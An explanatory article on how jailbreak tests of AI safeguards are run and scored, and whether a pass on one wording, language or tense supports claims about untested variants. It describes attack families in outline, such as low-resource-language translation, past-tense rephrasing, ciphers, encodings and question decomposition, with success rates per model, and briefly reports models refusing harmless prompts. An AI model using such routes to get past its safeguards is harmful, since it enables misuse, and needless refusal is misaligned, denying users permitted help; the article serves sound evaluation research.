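# When passing one attack variant supports safety claims about untested variants

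## What does it mean for an AI system to pass a safeguard test?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give answers that could help a person do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. Developers therefore build safeguards around their models, pay people to attack those safeguards before release, and publish the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. The results show only how one version of the system responded to the inputs that one group of testers sent it, but regulators and customers read them to learn whether anyone will be able to misuse the system.

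A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three kinds: system safeguards, which keep people who already have access from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the protection working as new attacks appear. The most familiar system safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Another is the classifier, a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays bounties for reported vulnerabilities and retrains on newly found attacks every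 24 hours.

A jailbreak is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that gets past safeguards. A red team is a group of people whom the developer pays or otherwise rewards for finding jailbreaks without causing harm. Automated attackers now do part of this work. Red teams look hardest for universal jailbreaks, which a person can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Some sources define "universal" more strictly than others. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition, under which the method must turn any question into an input that gets an answer as good as unrestricted access would give.

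### How one test runs

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break a jailbreak test into parts. The tester starts with a set of base requests, each of which states a harmful goal in plain words. An attack is a transformation τ that turns a base request P into a new prompt τ(P), for example by adding a sentence or translating it. Sending the request unchanged counts as the simplest attack. The target system L, running in some configuration φ, returns a response. A judge J, human or automated, then compares the response with the original request and scores it 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. With one attempt at each of n requests, the attack success rate is the average score:

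$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\varphi);\,P_i\big)$$

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. The rate is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets answered, and a tester may have made hundreds of attempts at each request. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn the rate into a pass or a fail. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats the choice of metric and threshold as the main obstacle to basing release decisions on such tests.

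A safeguard test can be flawed before any attack is applied if some of its base requests are harmless, because a model can "fail" on those requests by being ordinarily helpful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks and found one about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests on political activities, they judged that one clearly violated the relevant usage policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted.

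The configuration of the target matters at least as much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, the model had no system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the messages. On the consumer site claude.ai, which adds a system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The same model therefore gave about eleven times as many responses that the grader marked as harmful through the API as on claude.ai. Both runs also left out further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. A claim that Fable 5.1 passed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration tested. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the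 research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

### One request, many variants

Users can seek the same prohibited information in many ways. Suppose a publisher's chatbot discusses its detective novels but must not reveal the endings. A tester types "Who killed the colonel?" and the chatbot declines. A determined reader could still ask which character goes to prison in the last chapter, put the question in Portuguese, request a scene in which two friends discuss the ending, or upload a photo of a handwritten question. She could also ask, in separate conversations, who was in the library at nine o'clock, who owned the revolver, and whose alibi was false, then work out who the killer is.

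Each of these is a variant, or one particular way of putting the same goal to the system, once its exact words, language, format and order of messages are specified. Variants that rely on the same mechanism form an attack family, so all the translations belong to one family and all the invented scenes to another. Some variants differ only in surface form, meaning the wording or language of the request, not what it asks for. The reader who splits her question into innocent-looking parts is using decomposition, which also changes what each message asks for.

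Ten wordings, seven languages and two formats give 140 variants of one question about one novel, not counting those that add an invented scene or split the question up. A tester can write out all 140 and run them. Researchers call an attack static if the tester fixes it in advance like this, and adaptive if the tester revises it based on the target's responses. Anthropic's system card describes an automated adaptive attacker for hacking tasks, a language model without refusal training in the role of a human red teamer. It can call the target up to 400 times, is told when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A tester can't list in advance the variants that such an attacker will produce.

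### What the grader counts, and how often the attacker may try

Two testers can report different attack success rates for the same responses if they use different graders. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran an attack that appends a computed string of characters to each request against two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automated graders from the research literature, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found no real difference between the models (4.2% for one and 5.0% for the other), but one grader rated Llama 3 safer than Llama 2 and another rated it less safe, although only the second difference was statistically significant after correction. The graders agreed about most responses but disagreed about most of the ones that the human had marked as successes,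 which are where a tester most needs them. All eight marked 918 responses as failures and 10 as successes, and the remaining 112 included 39 of the human's 48 successes.

Some of the disagreement between graders was plain error, as when a grader flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some of it reflected different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two graders flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Graders also differ over whether an attack succeeds when the model does what was asked or when its output could plausibly hurt someone. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave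 none.

Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of grader error in a formula. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take a system with a true rate of 6% and a pass mark of 5%. A grader that catches 70% of real successes and wrongly flags 0.5% of failures will report about 4.7% on average, and the system passes. Errors in the other direction are possible too. Anthropic describes its own grading of the single-message test as deliberately conservative: it marked down responses that refused a drug question and then volunteered detail on safer injection. A more lenient grader would have reported more than 94.67%.

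The number of attempts can change a test result more than the choice of grader can. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1%, that chance is about 39% after 50 tries and 98% after 392.

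The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. A new attack had scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31 against the same model, but the new one was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and the older one on a single response. In their own experiment, they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with a published figure of 31% for one response each. These were the same 160 requests that included the dating-app question, so 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 was. It is still good evidence of how repetition affects a success rate, and a pass is hard to interpret when the number of attempts isn't reported.

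### From a test result to a safety case

Developers run these tests to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its claims have to be general because once a model is public, anyone with access can send it anything. In its principles, the AI Security Institute advises developers to begin by turning a usage rule, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The requirement doesn't specify a wording, language or file format, but every test uses particular ones.

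Between the particular test and the general requirement lies a ladder of claims, each broader in reach than the one before.

| Claim | For the publisher's chatbot | Premise that the step up requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system refused this prompt | It declined once when a tester typed "Who killed the colonel?" | The grader read the response correctly |
| This variant fails | That question, typed that way, does not get the name | Further tries would go the same way |
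| This family fails | No translation of the question gets the name | The translations tested stand in for the others |
| No tested attack is universal | None of the testers' tricks gets the endings of most of the novels | The novels in the test are typical of the catalogue |
| Misuse risk is below a threshold | Fewer than one reader in 10,000 learns an ending from the chatbot | Readers will not find better tricks than the testers did, and lesser tricks will spoil few endings |

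The right-hand column lists bridging premises, the extra assumptions needed to extend an argument from tested variants to untested ones. These premises may well be true, and a developer may have good evidence for them, but the refusals themselves don't provide it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes behavioural safety, the refusal of specific formulations, from structural safety, a robust tendency to avoid the harm however someone asks for it. A model with only behavioural safety can produce the same results on a given list of prompts as a model with structural safety, so those results on their own don't justify the step from a variant to its family.

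The fourth claim is broader than the third because it covers every attack the testers tried across a whole domain, but weaker because it allows any of those attacks to succeed on a few requests. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. It also reported 11 candidate breaks on four particular tasks, which is compatible with that finding. The claim covers only tested attacks, so a summary that omits the word "tested" turns a report about 74 hours of work into a claim about every attack that anyone might devise.

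The last step, from the test result to real attackers, requires the largest inference. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the simplest argument for it, which is that if the developer's own people cannot cause harm in a test, outsiders will not be able to either. They call this argument naive because a real attacker may put in far more effort. They propose giving the red team advantages that outsiders lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened version of them. This makes it more believable that outsiders will do no better than the red team, but the argument still depends on that assumption.

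Developers do make the strongest kind of claim. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak evaluations for hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. OpenAI had other grounds besides the refusal rate, including classifiers, stricter limits for high-risk accounts and further red-teaming, and it promised details in a later system card. The announcement does not state the premises connecting these measures to its conclusion.

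Kaur shows mathematically why someone must supply an assumption that links the inputs in the test to the inputs in use. Without one, a test that finds no failures places no upper limit on harm in use. Suppose a system fails on inputs that testers almost never sample but users often send. A long series of tests can then find no failures even though most users' requests in deployment get harmful answers.

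## What does a pass on one variant tell us about another?

The smallest step from a tested input to an untested one is between two variants of the same request. The publisher's chatbot refused to name the killer when a tester asked in English. Whether it will also refuse in Portuguese depends on transfer, the extent to which a result on one variant holds on another.

A tester can measure transfer by putting the same set of requests to the system in both forms. Say that the system passes on a variant when it withholds the harmful help and fails when it gives it. For variants A and B, the tester compares

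$$P(\text{fail B}\mid\text{pass A})\quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{fail B})$$

To see what a pass on variant A implies about variant B, we compare the chance of failing on B among requests that passed on A with the chance of failing on B among all requests. If the two are equal, a pass on A gives no information about B. If the first is zero, every request that passed on A also passes on B.

Real cases usually lie in between. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in English and in machine-translated Chinese. The model gave unsafe answers to 28 of them in English and 50 in Chinese. Of these, 24 requests got unsafe answers only in Chinese and 2 only in English, so the remaining cells of the table are 26 requests with unsafe answers in both languages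 and 318 with safe answers in both.

| | Unsafe in Chinese | Safe in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Safe in English | 24 | 318 | 342 |
| Total | 50 | 320 | 370 |

A randomly chosen request has a 13.5% chance (50 in 370) of getting an unsafe answer in Chinese. That chance falls to 7.0% (24 in 342) if the request passed in English and rises to 93% (26 in 28) if it failed. A pass in English therefore removes only about half the risk of an unsafe answer in Chinese.

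The pass could hardly have done better. English exposed only 28 failures and Chinese exposed 50, so at least 22 requests had to pass in English and fail in Chinese, which is 6.4% of the 342. A formula shows why this happens in general. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the chance that two safeguards both fail on one prompt in terms of their separate failure rates and the correlation ρ between their failures. The same algebra works for two variants of one request:

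$$P(\text{fail both}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Subtracting this from $p_B$ and dividing by the share of requests that pass on A gives

$$P(\text{fail B}\mid\text{pass A}) = p_B - \rho\sqrt{\frac{p_A\,p_B(1-p_B)}{1-p_A}}$$

For GPT-4o-mini in English and Chinese, ρ is about 0.66, a strong correlation. But the amount subtracted shrinks as $p_A$ shrinks. When hardly any request fails on A, a pass on A is expected and barely changes the estimate for B, so a test that a model nearly always passes is weak evidence about other forms of the same requests.

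How well a pass on one variant predicts a pass on another also depends on which of the two was tested. Of the 320 requests that passed in Chinese, only 2 failed in English, so a pass in Chinese cuts the chance of failing in English from 7.6% to 0.6%.

Anyone who has this table already has the Chinese result and doesn't need to infer it. The table helps only with requests or models that nobody has tested in Chinese, and using it for those requires the further assumption that they will follow the same pattern.

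### Why similarity is not enough

In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the facts offered for a claim, which he called data, from the warrant, a general statement that permits the step from those facts to the claim. In his example, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Someone who doubts the warrant needs to see its backing, here the nationality statutes, rather than more proof of where Harry was born. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* describes backing as the answer to why the warrant holds. If a warrant has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably".

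A bridging premise is a warrant in this sense. Suppose a developer claims that a model will refuse a request in Chinese because it refused in English, and a critic asks why the English result supports that claim. Running another thousand prompts in English would add data but wouldn't answer the critic's question.

The fact that two requests mean the same thing isn't enough to justify inferring a pass on one from a pass on the other. The philosopher of science John Norton explains why in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemists rely on the first, but nobody should rely on the second, because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes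 that "All induction is local", meaning that inductions are justified by facts about their particular subject, not by a universal rule. Even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in forms with different melting points.

In a later chapter, *Analogy* (2011), Norton applies the same argument to resemblance. Dark patches on the moon look like seas but contain no water, and whales resemble fish but have no gills. A general principle that things alike in some ways are alike in others would need a formula for which ways count, and Norton finds none.

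Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested a jailbreak that teaches a model a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher. At one cipher setting, increasing the number of teaching examples from one to two cut the success rate against Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28% to zero. At another setting, the same change moved it from 81% to 80%. The variants in both pairs differ by one teaching example, so a tester could not have predicted from their similarity which pair would have similar success rates.

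Norton relies on a fact that somebody can check instead of on similarity. The reliability of "some, therefore all" as a rule is hard to assess, but a chemist can find out whether a substance is an element. A developer can likewise find out whether Chinese and English messages pass through the same classifier, and whether its designers trained it on both. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a critique of Norton, objects that the main disputes about induction are about people's standards and aims for it, not about facts. This objection has some force for safeguards. Two people can agree that the chance of failure after a pass is 7.0% and still disagree over whether that is low enough to tell a regulator that the model refuses in Chinese.

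### Four bridging premises

We can generalize from one sample of bismuth to others because bismuth is an element. Four kinds of premise could support a similar inference from a pass on one attack variant to a claim about another: a shared cause, random sampling, coverage and a harder test. Each premise needs its own evidence.

A shared cause means that the system refuses both variants for the same reason, and the reason doesn't depend on anything that differs between them. If the publisher removed the last chapter of every novel from the material the chatbot can read, and the endings appear nowhere else in its training data, the chatbot can't reveal them in any language. If the publisher instead installed a filter that blocks messages containing the word "killed", the question in Portuguese gets through. Both chatbots decline the English question, so that refusal alone doesn't show which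 chatbot the publisher has. Agreement between very different tests is better evidence of a shared cause. Norton's example is the physicist Jean Perrin, who showed that about a dozen different methods of measuring Avogadro's number, which fixes the size of atoms, gave roughly the same value. This would be an astonishing coincidence if there were no atoms. Similarly, refusals of a translation, a photo and an invented scene support a shared cause much more than refusals of a dozen near-identical paraphrases do.

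With random sampling, the tester defines a population of variants and draws from it by chance. The publisher might draw 200 questions from everything that readers typed last year. Because the draw is random, the results support a conclusion about the rest of last year's questions, within a margin of error that depends on how many the publisher drew. That conclusion doesn't cover new questions that a reader deliberately invents.

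A tester can also argue from coverage, without relying on chance, that every variant that matters is close to a tested one in the respects that decide whether it works. The weak point is the list of tested variants, because the results don't show which kinds of attack are missing from it. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 15 of the 30 never succeeded and the average success rate was 9%. But one attack, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, succeeded on 82% of requests. A tester who tried only the 15 attacks that failed would have reported a perfect score.

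Arguing from a harder test assumes that the tested variant strains the safeguard at least as much as the untested ones would. Norton discusses a related idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. GPT-4o-mini fits the assumption, because Chinese was the harder form and a pass in Chinese left only a 0.6% chance of failure in English. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model in the same experiment, failed on 14.9% of the requests in English and 7.8% in Chinese, so English was the harder test for that model, and a developer who applied one model's ranking to the other would be wrong. Shah and colleagues' proposal to give red teams advantages that outsiders lack relies on a similar assumption about the attacker's resources rather than the language.

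### Five wordings of 370 requests

The two languages in the worked example were part of a larger comparison, in which Zhou and colleagues put 370 requests into five surface forms. The requests came from two public collections, with 100 each on physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. The five forms were the original English; a Chinese translation; a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language and back; a mixed version, with Chinese noun phrases in an English sentence; and an indirect version, which turned the request into a hypothetical question. Some earlier studies had asked the target model to do the rewording itself, which confuses its skill at rewording with its willingness to help. Zhou and colleagues instead prepared the text in advance and gave the same versions to all five models, which were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash,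 Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

A comparison of attack success across languages depends on how accurately the grader judges responses in each language. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues report that attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to a language model with scoring instructions. Zhou and colleagues used a Claude model as the grader, because Anthropic had made none of the five models under test, and checked it against a person who labelled 185 responses without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement on whether a response was unsafe, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.86 overall, 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixed form. The grader was slightly less reliable outside English, but the difference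 was too small to produce the main results. They also ran a keyword detector, which marked fewer than 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

They also had to separate the effect of wording from the effect of asking again, so they sent the original English requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 with the randomness setting at zero. The text of the answers often changed (in 98% of DeepSeek's repeats), but the safety verdict didn't change for any of the 370 requests. This puts the true rate at which requests become unsafe through repetition alone below about 1%.

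Rewording did change verdicts. The table gives the share of all 370 requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
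| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

Between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in another. Among only the requests that passed in the original wording, about 6% to 15% were unsafe in another. All five forms together exposed more failures than the worst single form, by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval for that gap excluded zero for every model.

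No form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four rewordings with the original on each of the five models. Six of the 20 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In five of those six, the rewording made the model safer, while GPT-4o-mini became less safe in Chinese. The comparisons had little statistical power, so they may have missed smaller effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example of a model whose failure rate stayed the same across forms while the requests it failed on changed. It failed on 15.1% of requests in each of the original, Chinese and mixed forms, but on 20.5% in at least one form.

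Some of the protection arose because the rewording had made the question milder. The grader judged that the indirect version kept the original intent in 82% of cases, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. Excluding versions that had lost the intent lowered the combined figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9% and did not change it for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

Passes carried over to a large extent. If the five forms had failed independently, between 26% and 58% of requests would have failed in at least one form, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the wording, so a pass on one form is some evidence about the rest.

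Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the failures exposed by all five forms together a tester would find with fewer forms. On average across the models, one randomly chosen form exposed about 53% of those failures, two exposed 73%, three exposed 85% and four exposed 93%. For a single form, the share ranged from 37% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper recommends testing roughly three forms, but readers should be cautious about assuming that three are enough to establish safety.

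The same paper warns that the five forms are not a sample from any defined population, so 85% is a share of the failures found with these five forms, not of all failures. Three of the four rewordings also came from the same machine-translation tools. Related wordings tend to produce the same failures, which makes testing only a few of them look sufficient.

Rewording also led the models to refuse harmless prompts. When Zhou and colleagues put 250 such prompts through the same process, the models answered 6% to 18% of them in the original form but refused them in another. The harmless and harmful prompts covered different topics, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that these models respond inconsistently to rewording in general.

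All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures should not be used as estimates for the models of late 2026. The experiment covered only single messages in two languages, and it cut answers off at 256 tokens (roughly 200 English words), which may have hidden harmful detail later in them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers ten languages and 61 model configurations. The finding that repetition made no difference holds only for plain requests with sampling randomness set to zero. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that for nearly one jailbreak prompt in five, ten responses to the same prompt ranged from the lowest possible harm score to the highest.

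### Average, worst form and union

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate averages 10.2% over the five forms and is highest, at 14.9%, on the original English. The union, the share of requests that fail in at least one form, is 27.8%. The average can never exceed the worst form's rate, which can never exceed the union.

Which rate matters depends on who chooses the wording. The average applies to a user who picks a form without regard to whether it works. The rate for the worst single form applies to an attacker who uses one form for every request. The union applies to an attacker who can try all five forms on each request and keep whichever answer is useful. It also applies to a claim that a model refuses a request however a person words it, since one successful wording makes that claim false.

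Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers made this point before chatbots were common. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two images and two attacks, each of which fools the classifier on a different image. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds every time. With n images and n attacks that each work on a different image, the strongest single attack has a success rate of 1/n, while the union of all attacks still has a rate of 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends counting an example as a success for the attacker if any attack works on it, but notes that in practice the strongest attack often comes close to the union. The two rates are fairly close for GPT-4o-mini, at 13.5% for the strongest attack and 16.8% for the union, but clearly not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

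Maple and colleagues found larger gaps when they varied the settings of two jailbreak methods on small open models. The share of requests on which an attack succeeded in at least one setting was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share at its best single setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cipher attack succeeded on 2.7% of requests on average over 36 settings, on 17% at its best setting, and on 43% in at least one setting. The researchers argue that the best setting alone doesn't show everything an attacker can do, because it leaves out the requests that only other settings unlock.

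Their unions probably overstate the effect of varying the settings. They drew one response per request at each of the 36 settings, so part of the gain may come from asking 36 times. Grading errors also add up. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, it would mark about 30% of requests as broken after 36 responses even if every response were safe. A union therefore needs a repeat-run check and an accurate grader more than an average does. Zhou and colleagues had both, so their smaller gaps are better evidence.

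Even a well-measured union covers only the forms that somebody tried, and adding a sixth could raise it but not lower it. The union can also overstate what a particular attacker will achieve because, as Goodfellow notes, a service may ban an account that is visibly trying one attack after another, and some attackers have too little time to try many. People who hold their own copy of a model can avoid such bans by testing attacks in private. Limits on attempts would have to be very tight to matter for the five wordings here, since an attacker limited to three chosen at random would still reach about 85% of the requests that all five unlock.

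## Does refusal in one wording or language carry over to others?

Developers can show a model only a limited set of harmful requests during refusal training, so they rely on it to refuse others that look different. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described one way this fails, which they called mismatched generalization. A model learns from a vast range of text and later from a much smaller set of refusal examples, so it gains many abilities that those examples don't cover. It can then understand an unfamiliar kind of harmful request and answer it, because its refusal training doesn't extend to requests of that kind.

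The clearest example was a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of 32 encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, gave harmful answers to 3%, but only because it mostly couldn't read the requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear.

The same experiment shows that a repair can stop one kind of attack and leave others working. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from April 2023, refused every harmful request framed as role-play. It also refused a harmless control question framed the same way, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the framing itself. But when Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks once each on all 32 harmful requests, every request was answered under at least one attack.

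### Rare languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested whether refusal carries over to languages with little text on the internet. They machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent each version once to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, which answered 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. When an attacker could try each request in four low-resource languages, GPT-4 answered 79% of the requests at least once, compared with 11% when the four languages were Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi. Encoding the requests succeeded on only 0.2% of them, perhaps because OpenAI had already fixed that weakness. If so, the fix did not extend to requests in Zulu.

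For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), native speakers translated 315 requests into nine languages to make MultiJail, a test set that researchers still use. The same version of GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the requests in English, compared with averages of 4% in three high-resource languages and 10% in three low-resource ones. An attacker who tried each request once in all nine languages would have succeeded on 27% of the requests.

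Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about how bad the problem was comes from their choice of languages. The low-resource group in MultiJail is Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while Yong and colleagues used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and counted Bengali as mid-resource. The two studies' rates for Bengali are close, at 12.7% and 13.3%, even though they used different requests, translators and graders. A result for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages the testers chose.

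Commercial models have improved since then. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language (17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili). Every model still had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, and a test with so few requests could easily miss a gap of several percentage points.

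The improvement is probably smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their Swahili results with the 83% rate that Deng and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in 2023. But ChatGPT's average for plain requests in the three low-resource languages was only 15%, and most of that came from Bengali. The 83% must come from a second set of runs, in which each request included a well-known jailbreak text.

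Other recent results show large gaps between languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in Yoruba than in English. Whether refusal carries over from English thus depends on the model as well as the language.

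One explanation is that models can refuse in these languages but often fail to detect that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work on 14 languages, which found that the internal signal that triggers refusal in English also triggered it in the others. However, the models were worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones outside English.

### The past tense

Rewording a request in plain English can also get past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had a language model rephrase each one as a question about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but for 88% of them, at least one of 20 rephrasings got an unsafe answer. A single rephrasing was enough for 57%, so most of the effect came from the tense rather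 than the number of attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 0% to 53% with 20 attempts.

Putting the requests in the future tense worked less well than putting them in the past tense, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both changes alter a sentence by about the same small amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained a larger number of harmful requests about hypothetical or future events than about past ones, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent.

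These successes are hard to grade because some questions about history are more innocent. A second automated grader put GPT-4o's success rate at 65% instead of 88%. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, had success rates of 84% and 78%, but many of their answers were too general to be much use to an attacker.

Refusal carried over easily from one past-tense request to another once the training included the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on past-tense versions of the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, while refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

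Models still answered many past-tense requests two years later. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent past-tense versions of 100 requests once each to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The attack succeeded 57% of the time on average, including 45% on GPT-5 and 61% on o3, another OpenAI reasoning model. The grader saw only the response and counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so an ordinary account of how extortion rackets used to work might count as a success. These rates therefore probably overstate the danger, and they don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

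### Refusals, garbled answers and graders

A low success rate in a rare language can mean that the model refused or that it didn't understand. Yong and colleagues had people sort GPT-4's responses into three groups, which makes it possible to separate the two. The attack success rate is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{ASR} = u \times c$$

where u is the share of responses that are clear enough to count as an answer or a refusal, and c is the share of those clear responses that are answers. The last column of the table gives c, calculated from their figures.

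| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |

The last column shows that the low attack success rates in Guarani and Hmong owed little to refusal. Attacks succeeded about as often in Guarani as in Bengali, but GPT-4 refused 81% of the requests in Bengali and only 18% in Guarani. Attacks succeeded much less often in Hmong than in Zulu, even though GPT-4 refused hardly any requests in Hmong. The column doesn't predict what a model with perfect Hmong would do, because the requests that GPT-4 understood may have been unusual.

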